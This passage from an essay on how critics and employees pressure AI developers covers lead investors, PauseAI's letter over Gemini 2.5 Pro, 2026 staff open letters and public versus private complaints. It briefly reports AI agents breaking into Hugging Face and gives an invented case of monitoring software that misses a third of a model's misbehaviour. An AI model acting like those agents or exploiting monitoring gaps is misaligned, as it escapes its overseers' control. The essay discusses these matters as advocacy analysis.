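The newer study is more useful on how to organise a group. At first, all the investors in a PRI project had equal responsibilities. In 2010 PRI began trying projects in which one or more lead investors did most of the work and the others supported them. The lead investor acted as the company's point of contact, sent the invitations and reported back to PRI. From mid-2012 nearly every new project worked this way. Efforts with a lead investor succeeded 72.6% of the time and those without one 32.8%, even though the groups without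 leaders were larger.

After adjusting for differences between the companies and the groups, Dimson and colleagues estimate that a lead investor raised the chance of success by 23 to 31 percentage points. About 41% of the leaderless groups had at least one investor who resembled a typical leader, but these groups did no better than the rest. So a capable member apparently isn't enough unless someone appoints that member to lead. Groups did better still when the leader came from the target company's country.

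These figures warrant caution. Most of the efforts with leaders happened later, when investors may have been more experienced or companies more receptive. More experienced groups were no more successful, which counts against experience as the explanation, and leaders still helped in the period when PRI used both arrangements, though by less. PRI and the investors also defined success themselves, often as any improvement on a scorecard, and success rates ranged from 0% for one project to 100% for another.

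All this evidence concerns shareholders talking privately to listed companies, so it can't show whether a public letter works on an AI developer. The finding about leadership probably transfers better than the success rates. People can very easily sign an open letter and do nothing else, and if the company offers to talk, a thousand signers can't all join the discussion. The organisers should choose someone in advance to negotiate, check what the company does and report back to the other signers.

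### A harsh group can help a mild one

Critics who disagree about tactics can also work in separate groups. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, the study that described the pressure on Staples, models how this works and includes an online experiment. In the model, two companies compete to work with a friendly campaign group, which can accept only one. The rejected company faces a hostile group and must concede as much as the hostile campaign would have cost it.

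In the simplest version of the model, each company offers the friendly group changes worth as much as the group's endorsement plus the harm the company avoids from a hostile campaign. If the endorsement is worth 5 and the campaign would do 10 in harm, both companies offer 15. If the campaign would do 20 in harm, both offer 25, even though the friendly group is no more demanding. When the threatened harm to one company rises by 9, that company raises its offer by 6, and its rival raises its own by 3 to stay competitive.

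For the experiment, the researchers recruited people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and gave them roles in an invented dispute about internet privacy. The dispute involved a friendly group, PrivacyPlus, and a hostile one, Stryker, which threatened a damaging hacking campaign. Of the two companies, Adcom already had a basic privacy policy and Tracker had none. The more harm Stryker threatened, the more the companies offered PrivacyPlus.

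Adcom offered less than Tracker but was still more likely to be chosen, because both groups tended to favour the company with some record of good conduct. Participants playing PrivacyPlus also gave some of their resources to Stryker. In the model, a friendly group should pay half the cost of the hostile campaign if it cares about what both groups achieve, but about a third if it cares only about its own results.

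The experiment used online participants, written instructions and fixed payoffs, and its rules forced the losing company to give in. The researchers set out to measure how people play such a game and did not claim to test whether the theory is true. Frontier developers can fight back or ignore both groups, and no safety organisation's endorsement protects a developer from every other critic. The effect on rivals is most likely to carry over, since developers watch how critics treat their competitors. A friendly group that secretly funds a hostile one would also have trouble explaining itself if the developer found out.

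### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 60 parliamentarians

PauseAI wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, which is more than most politicians would support. In 2025 its British branch asked members of Parliament to back the much milder demand that Google keep a promise it had made.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, it committed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment. The dates in the table come from PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* and two Fortune articles, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

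| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and publishes nothing about safety tests |
| 2 April | Google DeepMind tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that there is no model card (a short safety report) because the release is experimental |
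| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered whether the British or American government institutes tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers" but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
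| 29 August | PauseAI publishes an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians |

The protesters and the parliamentarians made the same three requests. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists them: define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and independent organisations test each model, and when. PauseAI members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter. The signers came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

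Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but had given it to the institute only after its release on 25 March.

The letter's clearest result was getting Google to say whether the government had tested the model. Google had not told journalists when they asked in April, but it did answer in August, when 60 legislators were asking. Its admission about timing also strengthened the complaint, because testers who first see a model after its release can't influence the decision to release it. On the other two requests, Google's statements included neither a definition of deployment nor a timetable. The model card, its correction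 and the longer report all came before the letter, so press questions and Google's own plans more likely prompted them.

PauseAI's timeline lists the journalists' questions but no private approach by PauseAI. The group may have written to Google privately and left that out. If it didn't, it went directly to a protest and an open letter. Google could hardly claim surprise after five months of coverage, but a private letter in May asking for the testers' names would have taken PauseAI very little effort.

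Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, criticised the letter in an online discussion. He doubted that Google had broken its promise to report on its models' capabilities, because the promise didn't specify when Google would do so. He thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, since most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally. He also considered Google a poor target, as it was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI.

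A defender of the letter replied that Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain, where the signers had influence. The defender added that it also had a comparatively good reputation to protect, whereas few people would have been surprised if Meta or xAI had published too little. Stein-Perlman hadn't read PauseAI's background document when he objected. He then apologised and agreed that on balance Google hadn't fully complied, though he didn't care much about these particular commitments.

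He was right that the wording is loose. "As appropriate" leaves a company free to decide that an outside evaluation isn't appropriate, so it is hard to call the institute's late access a clear breach. Google's failure to explain the government's role is a much better charge, because it had promised to do so and for months did not. A letter with only that charge would have left Google less to argue about. His critics had the better case on the choice of target. British parliamentarians can summon Google DeepMind's executives more easily than Meta's, and a company that cares about its reputation has more to lose.

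One participant in the discussion also preferred a report within a month of release to one on release day, because a strict deadline might make staff rush the tests. PauseAI could reasonably concede this, provided the company still finishes the tests before release.

### Two staff letters in 2026

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it dropped certain restrictions on classified work. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of both companies published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same uses.

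The signers faced Ana and Ben's problem on a larger scale, and their letter is unusually explicit about common knowledge. Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes its argument that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. The signers wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

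An early count in The Decoder gave nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450, all verified as current employees and about half of them anonymous. By March the total was almost 900, according to Fortune (2026). Each batch of names may have made it easier for the next to join, as in the example of the ten signers, but many of the later signers may simply have heard about the letter later. More than 100 Google employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, with similar demands.

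"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

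| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Ask | Refuse two specific military uses | Help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary |
| Signatures | Over 450, later almost 900 | 1,134 at launch, later over 1,300 |
| Anonymous | About half | About a quarter at launch |
| Senior signers | A letter from staff to their leaders | One chief executive and several chief scientists |

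The organisers of the February letter didn't work for any AI company, which was sensible because an employer can't fire an outsider for collecting names. The July letter also had outside help, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that built the system for checking signers' work email addresses. It is harder to keep a letter secret while it collects signatures. Bloomberg revealed that the July letter was circulating before the names came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but the leak did no visible damage.

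*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list, which had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers at launch. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Employees had less reason to hide their names than in February, because the letter demanded nothing of their employers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it. But signing in large numbers protects people only from punishment for signing. Jasmine Wang is listed as an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI dismissed her in October for reasons it said had nothing to do with speaking out.

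Some signers valued the letter mainly as a signal to their counterparts elsewhere. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and all the companies could see that the others also wanted to slow down. The letter could only partly show this, because no signer represents a Chinese developer.

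### When the developers endorse the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Endorsing it was easy because the signers had asked the government to act. Neither company had to delay a model, publish a test result or change a policy, and nobody can accuse either of refusing to do so.

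The signers had good reason to write to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which no company can risk slowing down alone, and some signers worried that a private agreement between companies would break competition law. Only a government can settle that problem. A single company can still take smaller steps, though. Axios reports that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, about a week before the letter became public.

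Critics can still use the endorsement in later private talks. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, so a critic could write to ask what it will contribute, and by when. It might lend staff, share data on how much of its research AI already does, or pay for work on checking whether other companies have really slowed down. Schulman wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved, which OpenAI could also agree to do immediately. If it declines, the critic can quote its statement beside the refusal. The endorsement is too vague to prove that a company has broken its word, but it makes the complaint much easier to explain to a journalist.

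The February letter was harder for the companies to evade because it named a specific limit. Critics can ask about "no domestic mass surveillance" in every later contract, including the military work OpenAI described to Amnesty International in June. At about the time of the letter, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same limits as Anthropic. The letter may have influenced that decision or merely coincided with it. The signers had less success in getting the leaders to put aside their differences. By 10 March, Fortune was reporting that Amodei had described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies".

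### The price of breadth

Organisers get signatures from people who disagree by choosing words that all of them can accept. In July this produced a sentence that supporters of quite different policies could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI said companies had to coordinate to slow down the race if humanity was to survive. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding regulation. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped the government's new powers would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said people would need much more clarity about what pacing meant.

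Nate Soares, who had commented on Altman's draft in 2023, went through the letter clause by clause. He liked the admission that society might need to buy time. He objected mainly to the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean the recent security breach, while some signers meant machines replacing humanity. He also thought that better security and oversight would be useless against AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes his criticism and agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defends it as the best available compromise between saying more and getting more, and more important, people to sign.

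That defence is plausible, but the February letter suggests that a precise demand doesn't always reduce the number of signatures. It made a specific demand and drew almost 900 names from Google and OpenAI, while the July letter had 521 from the same two companies at launch. The comparison is rough, because the two letters concerned different subjects, the February count is from well after publication, and half of the February signers stayed anonymous. The July letter's vaguer wording more clearly helped it attract senior signers. Amodei and the chief scientists of three other companies might not have signed a call for a slowdown on a particular date.

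Whether senior names are worth the loss of precision depends on the reader. A member of Congress who has never thought about automated AI research learns something important when the people running that research say it could get out of control. A developer's chief executive learns much less from a statement she agrees with that contains no request. Organisers can reasonably trade detail for famous names when they want to influence the government, but when they want to influence one company, they should make a request precise enough that the company has to answer yes or no, even if fewer people sign.

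They can also do both in sequence. The July site let signers add comments, and 70 of the 1,134 had done so by launch. Those comments show where the signers' agreement ended, but they don't provide a shared demand. A smaller group could publish a second letter asking each endorsing company to take one specific measure by a set date, such as telling the government within three months how much of its research AI now carries out. Signers of the broad statement wouldn't have to join, and the companies would find it harder to refuse after publicly agreeing with the reason for the request.

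## The case for skipping the private steps and the case for staying private

The usual advice to critics is to complain in private first and go public if that fails. Some critics of AI developers think the private steps only help the companies, while others think that anyone with access to a developer should almost never risk losing it by going public. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of criticism in mind. Someone who wants to warn the public that advanced AI may kill people has little to learn from a company's reply, but someone who suspects a company of hiding a test result may have misread the evidence, and a reply could correct the mistake before it is published.

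### Going public first

The case for publishing immediately has four premises:

1. A private complaint gives the developer time to prepare its defence.
2. A developer that keeps talks going without a decision can block publication without ever objecting to it.
3. Companies train and release models faster than they answer letters.
4. The people a model may harm have their own claim to know about the danger.

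If all four hold, a critic should publish at once and let the developer answer where everyone can read the reply.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, comes close to this position. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes its method as getting people's attention and then telling them about the problem. The group reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails. In little more than a year, and without needing a reply from any developer, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign. These figures are the group's own, and a lawmaker's support doesn't bind any developer.

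Other critics argue that developers already control too much of the debate. By their account, companies limit what outside evaluators may examine, then write the reports that everyone else relies on to learn about the models. Executives publish essays admitting the risks and sign petitions too vague to conflict with anything they are doing. They say a polite request for clarification goes to employees who either can't change the policy or have strong reasons to leave it alone. These critics want evaluators to refuse any job if they aren't allowed to disclose the limits on their work.

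A company can use advance notice to prepare its defence, but also to tell the critic that they have named the wrong document, as OpenAI could have done for Holly Elmore. A critic worried about a prepared defence can send only the factual claims, a day before publishing. A short, firm deadline is usually enough to deal with talks that drag on and releases that come quickly.

Publicity can also be slow to change anything. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on a Tuesday. By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their proposals included a special committee and a law requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. Fortune (2026)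 counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the frontier developers since 2023, and the earlier ones had less effect.

The most persuasive of the four premises is that the public has a right to know. In a 2025 online discussion, Nate Soares argued that lawmakers look to people inside the companies to find out whether the danger is real, and are confused when employees who want the race to stop never say so in public. This is a good reason to state an opinion about the danger immediately, since no company has the facts to correct it. It is a weaker reason to publish an unchecked accusation, which may be false and therefore of no use to the public.

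Dramatic warnings can also damage critics' credibility. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine themselves. Yet the same lawmaker thought Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported the special committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's staff from learning the subject themselves. A warning can apparently help prompt action even from people who don't believe it.

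### Staying private throughout

People who favor staying private usually argue that critics with access should protect it, because it gives them information and influence they would lose by going public. They add that outsiders often get the facts wrong and that hostility makes executives less willing to listen. Hardly anyone argues that critics should never go public.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a version of this view in the discussion with Soares. Others had urged employees to publicly support a ban on the most advanced AI, but Nanda doubted that a ban was politically achievable. He expected a public statement from him to either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company, and he worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He also thought outsiders read too much into a company's media rules, since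 the office that decides who may appear on a podcast has little to do with the engineers who decide whether to adopt a safer training technique.

Soares thought a researcher whose employer wouldn't let him call the situation insane on a podcast should consider leaving and giving that as his reason. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, were willing to call for shutting down all AI developers, including their own employer, but Soares thought a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter doesn't settle this disagreement, because it didn't ask anyone to stop. Soares and Nanda agreed that a frank memo to colleagues could do more good than a public statement by an unknown researcher.

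Some insiders have formal power over a company's decisions, which an outside critic with a contact on the safety team lacks. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano had worked on safety at OpenAI and later for the US government. The company's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of that board, so a director who objects in private also has a vote.

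*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023) is an early statement of the worry about hostility. Andrew Critch, who had spent about 12 years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much. OpenAI had released products and talked openly about its plans, which gave critics more to attack than quieter companies did. Critch feared that other developers would learn to say less. He also recalled that AI safety advocates had been incredibly rude to Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, between roughly 2015 and 2020, and partly blamed them for the poor quality of LeCun's later arguments about AI risk. This is one observer's recollection, and LeCun may have reached those views regardless of how advocates treated him.

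Critch objected to singling out the most candid company, not to public criticism in general. In the same post, he called for American regulators to sanction Microsoft and probably ban it from training large models. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and although he thought May 2023 was a bad time for protests, he considered peaceful protest a good response to many unanswered concerns. He also wrote that OpenAI had behaved as its announcements led him to expect. That became harder to believe a year later, when the company's exit agreements came to light. Critch doesn't seem to have publicly revised the post.

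Other people have changed their minds, in both directions. The blog post *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* takes back some criticism of Dario Amodei for building superintelligent AI while believing it has roughly a 25% chance of nearly wiping out humanity. The blogger still thinks Amodei's actions don't fit that belief, but is glad he admits to holding it, because attacking people for honest but inconsistent views may push them towards more comfortable false ones.

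Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, moved in the opposite direction. While writing *What just happened?* (2026), he was horrified to find that he had once downvoted a post about safety researchers' relations with the AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He now thinks that fear of criticising powerful people kept safety researchers from establishing common knowledge of who was fooling themselves and who was lying.

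So far, criticism has not visibly stopped developers' staff from discussing the worst risks. One of the Anthropic employees who backed Coxon's warning wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Critch's fear may still be justified for less dramatic subjects, such as test results, where a company can publish less and few people will notice.

Ngo's more serious objection to staying private is that silent insiders lend their reputation to the company. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, and thinks people took the presence of such a thoughtful researcher as evidence for the company's strategy, though Ngo admits he did no better.

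One of Ngo's readers replied that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, got the world's attention largely because he had worked at OpenAI, and might never have been noticed if he had been far-sighted enough to refuse to join. That is a reasonable defence of gaining access, but Kokotajlo became influential by leaving and speaking out. Access can also produce public information directly. In late August, as Chan notes, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach led to a detailed public report that nobody without access could have written.

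### Private first, with publicity in reserve

The case for complaining privately first is that a critic can still publish later, but cannot make the public forget an accusation. Henry Spira took this staged approach, as do the Red Cross and most of the animal welfare groups that negotiate with food companies.

The asymmetry is smaller than it sounds, because going public doesn't always end private talks. The Humane League's campaigns depend on food companies agreeing to terms after a public attack. AI developers may be less forgiving, but they also have reasons to settle a damaging dispute. Still, a critic who goes public can't get back the chance to let the company fix the problem before the public hears about it.

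The argument also depends on the critic remaining able and willing to publish. Suppose a private fix is worth 20 to the critic and a public post today is worth 10. A private letter has a 20% chance of producing the fix. If it fails, the critic can still post a month later, which is worth 9. Sending the letter first is then worth 11.2 on average (20% of 20 plus 80% of 9), more than publishing today.

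Now suppose that if the letter fails, there is a 25% chance that the private contact will have stopped the critic from ever publishing. Writing first is then worth only 9.4, and the critic should publish today. The two choices are equally good when that chance is about one in six. If the letter had a 40% chance of success, writing first would remain the better choice until the chance of losing the ability to publish reached about 63%. A critic should therefore worry most about losing that ability when the private approach is unlikely to work.

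After a leak, a critic can usually still publish but no longer controls the timing. The company may put out its own version first, and journalists may treat the critic's post as old news. A critic can prepare for this by writing the public post before sending the private letter. Leaks also damage the talks, because the company will suspect the critic even if someone else was responsible.

A duty of confidence is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher asks why a developer hasn't published some test results, and the developer offers to show them to her if she signs a confidentiality agreement. If she signs, she will learn more but be unable to publish what she learns. If she later criticises the company using facts she already had, it may accuse her of using its secrets. She should save a dated record of what she knew beforehand and, if possible, get an answer to her original question before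 she signs anything. Evaluators have the same problem when a developer keeps the right to approve what they publish. One critic of the companies estimated only a 10% chance that any leading developer would give up that right within a year.

Friendships can have the same effect without any agreement. A former OpenAI employee who took part in the 2025 discussion remembered being afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. Another participant described asking friends at AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer an international agreement to a race. In a typical conversation, the friend worried about losing face with colleagues and eventually suggested talking again in a few months. An outside critic who has lunch with a developer's staff every month will probably feel some of the same reluctance. Before the deadline, the critic can ask someone with no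 friends at the company to judge whether its answer is good enough.

Skipping the private steps is risky, even for people with far more power than an outside critic. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was soon back in charge. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. Defenders of the staged approach can argue that a private hearing would have left the board with a better case. People who favour surprise can reply that a warning might have given Altman more time to organise his supporters. The episode is only weak evidence for either side, because a dismissal is very different from a critical post.

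### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | What it favours | Why | When it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is imminent | Public first | A private answer would come too late | The details would help someone cause the harm |
| The facts are already public | Public first, with brief notice | There is no secret to protect and little to check | The documents may have an innocent explanation |
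| The developer is a repeat offender | Public first, or one short deadline | Earlier complaints show what another would achieve | The developer has since done something costly to earn trust |
| The critic depends on access | Private for longer | Publicity may end the access | Someone without access can make the same complaint |
| Only insiders can judge the ask | Private | Outsiders can't tell a good answer from a bad one | The company won't let any independent expert look |

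When these conditions conflict, imminent harm should usually take priority. Access is valuable mainly because it may help prevent harm, so there is little point in protecting it while the harm happens. The Red Cross's guidelines and the EU's whistleblower law both make exceptions when the normal steps would be futile or too slow. Even then, the critic should check that publicity can have an effect in time. A regulator with the power to stop a release may be more useful than a post that will take a week to reach readers.

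Of the conditions for staying private, the need for access is the easiest to abuse, because nearly every critic who enjoys talking to a developer can believe that the talks are important. Critics can test this belief by asking what their access has changed in the past year. A critic who can't name anything has little influence to lose by going public.

To call a developer a repeat offender, a critic needs a record of earlier complaints and how the company responded, not just one late report. The developer should also be able to regain private treatment, or it has no reason to improve. Essays and vague petitions require too little sacrifice to count. It would mean more if a company published an account of a safety incident before outsiders discovered it, or supported a law it had opposed as bad for its business. The critic who doubted that developers would give up control over evaluators'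 reports estimated a 20% chance that at least one leading developer would publish such an account within a year, and a 40% chance that at least one would support such a law in that time.

### Two cases with different answers

Both cases are invented, and they use the same scale as the example above, on which a private fix is worth 20.

On a Monday, a developer announces that it will publish a new model's weights on Thursday. In its test report, the developer rates the model's hacking ability above the level at which it has promised, in its safety policy, to keep a model's weights private. An outside researcher who has never dealt with the company notices the contradiction.

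She should publish that day. Both documents are public, the release is irreversible, and she has no access to lose. A post on Monday might be worth 10 to her. Three days of private emails would be worth only 2, even if she thought they had a 10% chance of stopping the release, because a post after Thursday would achieve almost nothing. She should still email the company at noon to ask whether she has misread the policy, and publish in the evening unless the company shows that she has. The post can quote the two documents without explaining how to use the model for hacking.

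In the other case, a researcher works at a non-profit that tests a developer's unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement. She finds that the monitoring software for one model misses about a third of her test cases of misbehaviour. The developer uses the model only for internal programming work and has no plans to release it. It may have other safeguards that would catch what the software misses, but she hasn't seen them.

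She should raise the problem privately. She can't tell how serious the gap is, and readers of a public post would know even less, so the post might be worth only 4. The company has good reason to want its monitoring to work, and she puts the chance of a private fix at 50%. Even if the agreement would leave her only an even chance of ever being able to publish after a failed private attempt, raising the problem privately is still worth 11. She should ask the head of monitoring which other safeguards cover the missed cases, and get a date by which the company will decide what to do.

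Her organisation can keep some freedom to speak by insisting before testing starts on the right to publish what it examined and what the company wouldn't let it see. Suppose the company then decides to let the model run its training servers from next week without fixing the gap. The danger is imminent, but the agreement still prevents her from publishing the results. She should call a lawyer that day about taking the results to a regulator.
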